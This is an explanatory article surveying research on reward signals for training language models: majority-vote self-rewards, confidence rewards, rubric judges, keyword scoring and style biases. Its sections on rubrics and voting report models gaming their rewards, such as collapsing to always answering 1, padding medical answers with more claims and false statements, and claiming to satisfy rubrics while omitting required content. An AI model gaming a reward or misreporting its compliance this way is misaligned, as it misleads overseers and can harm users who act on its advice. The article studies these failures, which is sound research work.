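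He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that voting makes a model settle on its most probable answer, right or wrong. The proof assumes that the same answer keeps winning and that its share grows at every step. One round of training multiplies the odds of that answer by at most e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If that factor is 2, the wrong answer to problem C can go from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% in three rounds, while the correct answer falls from 20% to 4.4%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about where the reward leads the model.

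### Wrong votes and accurate rewards

On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the correct answer to only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched what an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the winning answer and correctly earned 0, even when the winning answer was also wrong.

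This percentage makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem include one correct answer, three copies of the same wrong answer and 12 other wrong answers that are all different. The vote rewards the three copies and gives the other 13 answers 0. The reward is accurate for the 12 different wrong answers, or 75% of the attempts, even though the correct answer earns nothing and every rewarded answer is wrong. Youden's index J is 0 − 3/15 = −0.2 here. J is negative whenever the vote is wrong, because the vote then rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones. When the vote is right, J is 1. Whether training helps overall depends on how the updates from these two kinds of problem combine.

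### The model that always answered 1

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran the same kind of training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes among 32 attempts per problem and tested it on three sets of competition problems not used in training. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME papers, the best scores were about as high as those from training with an answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with the answer key. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key, and then fell sharply.

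As accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself jumped towards its maximum. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its boxed answer to every question, surrounded by a few meaningless words. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, although the correct answer is 8.

The vote can't penalise a model that always answers 1, because its answers always agree. It also can't correct this behaviour, because the answers all get the same reward, and equal rewards give no learning signal.

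He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

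### How problems pull one another to one answer

The three-problem example can't explain why a model would end up always answering 1. If training only moved the model towards the winning answer on each problem, A and B would stay correct. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes the collapse to the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem i are

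zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only that problem, v affects all problems, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from every problem. At first, half of the problems favour plus and half favour minus, so their effects on v cancel. Sampling then tilts v slightly by chance, say towards plus. Problems that favour plus now push harder that way and those that favour minus push back less, so the tilt grows.

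The tilt keeps growing only while the problems are undecided. With three attempts per vote, a problem that gives its preferred answer with probability p moves towards that answer at a rate proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F increases until p is about 79% and then decreases. Beyond that point, a small tilt shrinks. The outcome is therefore a race between the tilt and the individual problems. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, which gives the tilt more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above about

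ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F\*/F₀))

problems, where δ is the size of the first random tilt, F₀ is the initial value of F and F\* is its value at 79%. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and problems that began at 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. Problems that all began above 79% never collapsed, however many there were.

Ding also trained a small neural network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When rewarded by its own votes, the network often collapsed to one answer. It never collapsed when it was built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, and adding such a parameter back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although Ding did not test a language model. But the theory's forecasts, based on the network before training, were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

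### Why variety can't correct a wrong vote

One remedy is to reward the model for continuing to try different answers, which researchers call exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved a limit on this remedy in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*. If the model is trained on a single problem that doesn't share parameters with others, and the training rule treats all answers alike and changes smoothly with their probabilities, the answers always keep the same order from most to least probable.

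To overtake a wrong answer, the correct answer would first have to become as probable as the wrong one. From then on, the rule would change both by the same amount, so neither could pull ahead. In problem C, exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, but it can't raise it above the wrong answer that began at 50%.

Hwang and Hwang tested a bonus for rare answers on 128 MATH-500 problems, selected so that the majority vote was initially wrong on half of them. The bonus is c × −log(s), where s is the share of the group that gave the same answer. If seven out of eight attempts agree, the eighth gets a bonus that is c × log 7 larger than the others', but doesn't get the reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority. Its total reward is higher than theirs if c is greater than 1/log 7, or about 0.51. In the experiments, the actual threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6.

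| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 200 steps | Votes alone | Votes with the bonus (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Previously unsettled problems that collapsed to one answer | 66–79% | 0–2% |
| Problems with a correct answer in 32 attempts | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Single attempts that were correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but removed nearly all of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, which was 35.4% before training. Those extra answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 attempts, it was right on 56.9% of problems after training with the bonus, 52.6% after training without it, and 60.3% before training.

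The proof doesn't rule out help from other problems. In a multiple-choice experiment by Hwang and Hwang, the model's answers to some questions collapsed to one letter and later switched to another, which can't happen when each problem is separate.

### Why wrong votes can still point the right way

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this help from other problems is the main reason voting works. They note that TTRL raised the average accuracy of a single attempt on MATH-500 above 66.4%, the accuracy of the untrained model's vote. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy could not have risen above that of the first vote.

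Training adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. Wilson and colleagues found that a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its answers in the models they measured. They estimated that, in one batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where the vote was wrong.

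This works if the updates from wrong votes point in unrelated directions. The sum of B unrelated updates grows in proportion to √B, while the sum of B updates in a common direction grows in proportion to B, so the direction shared by the correct votes dominates in a large batch. Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the average update under several rewards with the update under an answer key. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

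| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Rewards that differ from the answer key | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with random errors | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error explains the estimates above 1. The length-dependent errors penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Random errors preserved the direction of training, but the same number of errors following a common rule did not. The vote matched the answer key within the margin of error on all five models tested.

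The comparison leaves out problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no signal there. But when every attempt is wrong, a vote can still reward the most common mistake, so the comparison omits some of the cases where voting does the most harm.

The training runs did include such problems, and training with the answer key raised accuracy more than training with voting. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the answer key. Training with voting did correct some wrong votes. Of 66 hard test problems on which the original vote was wrong, 13 had a correct vote after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

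In a more extreme case, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong vote, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. This is weaker evidence than it seems because random rewards can also raise the scores of some Qwen models.

### Where the two sides agree

Ding, like Wilson and colleagues, attributes the damage to errors shared across problems. A growing preference for the answer 1 is one such error, because it affects every problem in the same way. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widespread misconceptions for the same reason. In their survey of training without human supervision, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

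The results are also compatible because they come from different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, whereas the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment came after several hundred. Wilson and colleagues found that even within nine early steps, the errors of successive updates added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A single update can therefore be almost as good as one from an answer key even though a long series of such updates ends in collapse.

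The studies agree less on the choice of training problems. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems because they expect errors to accumulate when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. But He and colleagues' model saw each of its 32 problems about 600 times without collapsing, while training on larger sets failed. Ding's theory explains this, because a model trained on only a few problems settles on its answers before a shared bias can grow across them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

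### Rewarding confidence directly

Some developers skip the vote and reward a model for giving high probabilities to its own words. One reward is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Another is the negative of the average entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Like votes, these rewards rely on the model usually being right when it is confident.

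He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four confidence rewards and found early gains followed by decline. Rewarding the product of token probabilities led to very short answers. The product for ten tokens at 90% probability each is 0.35, while for 50 tokens at 95% each it is only 0.08, although the model is more certain of each token. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 almost perfectly predictable repeated tokens lowers the average to about 0.25.

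He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training made the model more certain of its most probable answer without changing whether that answer was right. Self-certainty, which rewards the model for moving its predictions away from an even spread over all tokens, declined more slowly than the other confidence rewards. But it favours confident answers on every problem, and an error shared across problems doesn't cancel out. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, self-certainty's cosine with the answer key was 0.90.

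### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to identify a stopping point close to the peak. Training only on the easiest third also prevented collapse for three passes through the data, even when they had no answer key and chose the easy problems by how strongly the model's attempts agreed. Ding's theory predicts this, because problems the model answers confidently resist a common tilt.

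They also took all votes from the original model before training began, so the labels couldn't drift with the policy. Training became more stable and reached a similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave much less of the improvement in each update.

Other methods change how the votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from other answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because keeping only the most common one discards minority answers that may be correct. *Co-rewarding* (2025) looks for agreement between answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it. On three Qwen models, its votes stayed accurate, while those of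 ordinary majority voting became much less accurate. Rephrasing can expose a mistake caused by the wording of a question, but probably not one caused by a misconception.

CoVo, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also examines how the model reached its answer. Among attempts with the same final answer, it gives more reward to those whose intermediate steps lead steadily towards that answer than to those that switch between alternatives. This can separate a reasoned answer from a lucky guess, but it can't detect a false premise.

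All of these signals come from the model itself. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside evidence by letting a check with an external tool change which answer wins the vote. On problem C, such a check could make the 20% answer win if a tool can test it and training hasn't already removed it from the samples.

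## What happens to accuracy when completeness is rewarded?

Voting works only when a program can compare answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. A question about how to treat an injury has many good answers, and no two attempts will match word for word. For such questions, developers often reward completeness with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria specific to each question.

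### From a checklist to a reward

A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the answer earns credit for avoiding it. An accuracy reward is a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the answer key.

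*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported gains that helped make the method popular. Language models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer to each. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, 0.9. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. An essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and an important one requires it to explain why doctors start with only part of the calculated amount.

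Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond. Their best method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, given without a rubric.

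In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues used this method in a further experiment, training on some of HealthBench's conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to score answers | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
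| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without one, and the best rubrics drew on reference answers. A rubric like the one about bicarbonate is partly an answer key, because it contains the correct dose. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so a gain there may reflect the completeness that training rewarded. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of accuracy, since its questions have known answers.

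### Two more mentions and one false claim

Suppose someone asks how to treat a mildly sprained ankle. Answers are graded on whether they mention rest, ice, compression and elevation, with a weight of 2 for each, and on whether everything in them is correct, with a weight of 1. A short answer recommends resting the ankle and applying ice wrapped in a towel. A long answer covers all four treatments but recommends holding the ice against bare skin for an hour, which can injure it.

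| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions rest | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions ice | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions compression | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Mentions elevation | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Contains no factual errors | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | **5/9 = 0.56** | **8/9 = 0.89** |

Training would favour the answer with the harmful advice, even though the judge has made no mistakes. Each extra treatment mentioned adds 2 points, while the first false claim removes 1, so adding a treatment raises the reward even if the model is certain to say something false about it. Further false claims don't lower the reward, because the answer has already failed the correctness criterion. The short answer would get the higher reward only if that criterion had a weight above 4, the combined weight of the two treatments it omits.

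### Credit for things the answer does not say

Real judges also make mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of judge errors and rubric faults separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three reference judges that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

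Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 100 and the reference judges unanimously reject criteria worth 65, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with reference judges before training | Exploitation rate |
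|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge can agree with the reference judges on 83% of all criteria and still be wrong about most of those it newly credits. The exploitation rate is measured only on criteria whose marks improved during training, where a policy's exploitation of the judge would appear.

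The weak judge's reward kept rising in both fields, but the reference judges' reward levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450, though it met the rubrics better than it had at the start. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and remained at 31.6% at step 450. The exploitation rate in medicine still rose by about 25 points in larger policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

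Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. The examples in the table apply them to the ankle question.

| What the judge did | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for ice and a time limit, and the answer mentions only ice. |
| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why elevation helps, and the answer only recommends it. |
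| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a compression bandage, and the answer recommends supportive shoes. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

The reference judges are language models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts. The reference judges' macro-F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 (out of 100), similar to how well human experts agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on the same test, so some of the credit that the strong judge gave and the reference judges rejected may have been deserved.

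Consulting three large models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers per question, and measured how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. It is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

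In all four runs, the gap tracked the reference judges' reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward. The weak judge's own reward did not signal this peak. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect faults in the rubric itself.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found the same divergence with Qwen3-8B, whose training reward rose while its scores from three stricter judges fell. To see what the training judges were crediting, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete the required material but keep general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When general remarks were deleted instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some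 of the original answers may never have contained the required material, which would make the judges look insensitive to its removal, but both judges still often gave credit for content that was not there.

Training can also produce answers that say they satisfy the rubric but omit the derivation or explanation it requires. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that such answers became more common during training. After 600 steps, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric score could not distinguish among the answers in those groups.

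A judge's agreement with better judges is a poor guide to how well a model trained with it will perform. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models with up to 12 different judges and scored the results with three reference judges. Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, had an agreement score (F1) of 0.76 on HealthBench's hard questions, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it was among the best. Qwen3-8B had almost the same agreement score, but the model trained with it performed worse than before training. A much weaker judge, with an agreement score of 0.54, seriously harmed the smallest model.

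This fits the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which the kind of error mattered more than its frequency. But Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors their judges made. They also scored the trained models against rubrics, so their results don't show whether the rubrics reward good answers.

### Counting keywords instead

A program can measure completeness without a judge. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model pick out the key points of each reference answer and a few keywords for each point. During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and gives each key point a score of

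(length of the longest matching sequence) / (number of keywords in the reference or the answer, whichever is larger)

Suppose the reference mentions rest, ice, compression and elevation in that order, and an answer mentions ice, rest and elevation. The longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both has two words, such as "ice, elevation", so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Repeating a keyword more often than the reference does can increase the denominator and lower the score. Jiang and colleagues average the key-point scores and combine the average with a reward for matching the reference's style, including its length.

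After this training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, compared with 37.2 when a judge applied rubrics. Its average on four tests with definite answers, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, rose from 74.9 to 78.2. So rewarding completeness doesn't have to make a model less accurate, at least when a good reference answer sets both the content and the length.

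But the program ignores the text around the keywords, so "Avoid rest, ice, compression and elevation" would earn the full content score for having all four keywords in the right order. A capable judge would reject that sentence, but the long answer about the ankle shows that even with a perfect judge, a false claim can receive almost no penalty.

### A strong judge and an incomplete rubric

To study the rubric's own faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 questions. The three reference judges chose between the two models' answers, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

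The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose rubrics they had not used in training.

| Quality | Original, training-type questions | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
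| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The strong judge did limit the damage: in medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65. (The first figure differs slightly from the table's because it comes from a separate comparison across all four runs.)

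Factual correctness could have fallen without individual statements becoming less reliable. The model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters with training. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to the same questions at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01).

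Suppose one claim in twenty is false. An answer with 20 claims contains one false claim on average, and an answer with 60 contains three. The judges' instructions give a score of 5 for one or two minor errors and 3 for three or four, so the score can fall by 2 points while the model's error rate stays the same. The longer answer is still riskier for someone who may act on any of its claims.

The judges also have instructions to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model. With different instructions, the judges might have preferred that model less than 78.4% of the time.

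### Why errors are harder to list than inclusions

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage to what the rubrics leave out. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, distinguishing presence criteria from absence criteria. Presence criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout, while absence criteria require it to avoid something, such as errors or invented details.

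| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic is mentioned | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Several items are listed | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific fact is stated | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety warning is included | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| The style is suitable | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
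| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight did not fit either group. The model improved most on safety warnings, which it can add to almost any answer without knowing more medicine. It improved much less on specific facts, which carried about half of the weight. After training, the model met the criteria for correct content slightly more often, which counts against the idea that it had become less accurate. But these criteria carried only 3.6% of the weight, so they gave the model little reason to leave out a doubtful claim.

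The imbalance arises because a physician can list the four treatments that a good answer about a sprained ankle should mention, but can't list every false thing a model might say about them. A rubric can include a criterion against holding ice to bare skin only if its writer anticipates that mistake. A general criterion against factual errors covers every mistake, but the judge then needs the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to supply in order to check each claim.

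Other rubric designers have had the same difficulty. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score after training stayed at 37.2%. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing useful pitfall criteria, which requires anticipating a model's most common or serious mistakes and often takes human intuition and expertise. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, includes many criteria for avoiding a particular wrong answer, which its designers wrote by predicting how models would fail. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, uses the same positive criteria for all models but gives each model its own negative criteria, based on the errors that model made. This works for a finished set of answers, but during training the policy keeps changing, and its errors may change too.

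Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their evidence. Their reference judges are models and may have the same blind spots as the training judges. The link between presence criteria, length and false claims is a correlation, since they did not change the rubrics to test whether it is causal. And they trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

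### The weighted sum as a second suspect

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides some of the missing evidence, using three training runs per setting and experiments that change the reward. It measures harm mainly by appropriateness, the score on HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient, for example by making an emergency referral clear. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics with a weighted-sum reward, its score for coverage of HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

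The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100 points. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which a simple paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one more relevant item, and still score several points higher.

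Where Mahmoud and colleagues blame missing criteria, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the sum, because it lets many easy criteria make up for one that matters. Three of its experiments help to compare these explanations, all starting from the appropriateness score of 26.0:

- Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of them raised the score to 34.9.
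- Keeping the sum but adding a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking raised it to 34.2.
- Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1.

Each change recovered only about a third of the loss, so both explanations have support, but neither accounts for most of the loss. The added criterion also had an advantage because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

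Although shorter answers did little for appropriateness, length has a large effect on rubric scores. Some evaluators now deduct about 2.9 points from HealthBench scores for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000, and add points for shorter answers. In *MeditronFO* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but its answers also grew by 1,810 characters, and the gain after this adjustment was 4.6. The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench Professional scores of 67.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 62.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without extended reasoning. After adjustment, the scores are 57.8 and 59.1.

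### Outside medicine

The harm from rubric training varies by field, and so do the judgments of judges who see no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from the original model with answers from models trained on rubrics in four fields. The table leaves out ties and pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original |
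|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the added completeness as worth the extra length, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. A preference without a rubric is therefore not a neutral measure of quality either, which is another reason for caution about the 78.4% in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison.

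Tests with an answer key avoid this disagreement. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, while the larger Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed. After training on science rubrics, their GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 3.6 and 6.9 points, although one of the three smaller models finished below its starting score. Both tests are multiple choice, so neither covering more topics nor adding a false remark affects the score. The results give little sign that rewarding completeness made the models lose knowledge, even where their written advice became much worse.

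## Why do fluent and confident answers earn reward when they are wrong?

Most rubric criteria concern what an answer contains. Fluency concerns how it is written, and DeepSeek used one rule of this kind when it trained R1, the reward for keeping to one language. R1-Zero may have mixed English and Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. *DeepSeek-R1* defines the language-consistency reward as

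r = (number of words in the target language) / (number of words)

The reward is the fraction of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. If 20 of 200 words in English reasoning are Chinese, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards for both reasoning and general questions.

### A rule for keeping to one language

DeepSeek tested the rule on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and describes the result in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The model kept to one language when trained with the reward, but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower programming scores because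 people find the output easier to read.

The rule does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a right answer and a wrong one can get the same score. "Twelve pens cost £8" and "Twelve pens cost £24" both earn 1 because both are entirely in English. A correct solution with one Chinese word in ten earns 0.9, less than a wrong solution entirely in English. The lower programming scores suggest that mixing languages sometimes helped the model. If so, the rule made correct answers slightly less likely.

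R1 also had an accuracy reward, which usually outweighs such differences, so the correct solution with some Chinese earns 1.9 in total and the wrong English one earns 1. But if every answer to a hard question is wrong and one is a tenth Chinese, GRPO reinforces the others for being in English, just as it can reinforce wrong answers for their format.

The reward from this rule is limited, because the policy can't earn more from it once all the reasoning is in English. But judges can also reward length, confidence and praise, which a policy can keep adding.

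### Length, layout and confidence

A judge can see an answer's style directly but has to work out whether the answer is correct. People who know a subject often write about it clearly and confidently, so style is a reasonable clue to correctness when a judge can't check the facts. Style stops being a clue once training rewards the policy for writing clearly and confidently whether or not its answers are correct.

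In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured such biases in five strong reward models, including the best then available. The models still favoured length, overconfidence and agreement with the user, despite earlier work on removing these biases. They also found that scores depended on the order of the answers and on whether the style resembled that of particular models. They used a few labelled examples to adjust the reward models' internal activity, which reduced the simpler biases, but others resisted this treatment.

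Length is the easiest of these to measure. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Always picking the longer answer, without reading either one, matched people's choices 65.1% of the time, while two strong reward models matched them about 77% of the time. The 65.1% isn't a pure measure of bias, because longer answers are often better.

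In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used such a scorer, a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on open-ended questions. By step 60, the policy's answers had reached the maximum length of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 and four of the researchers then rated answers from 1 to 5. The researchers did not know which model had written each answer.

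| Model | Words per answer | GPT-4's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before this training | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the general reward model | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, without this training | 220 | 4.13 | 3.61 |

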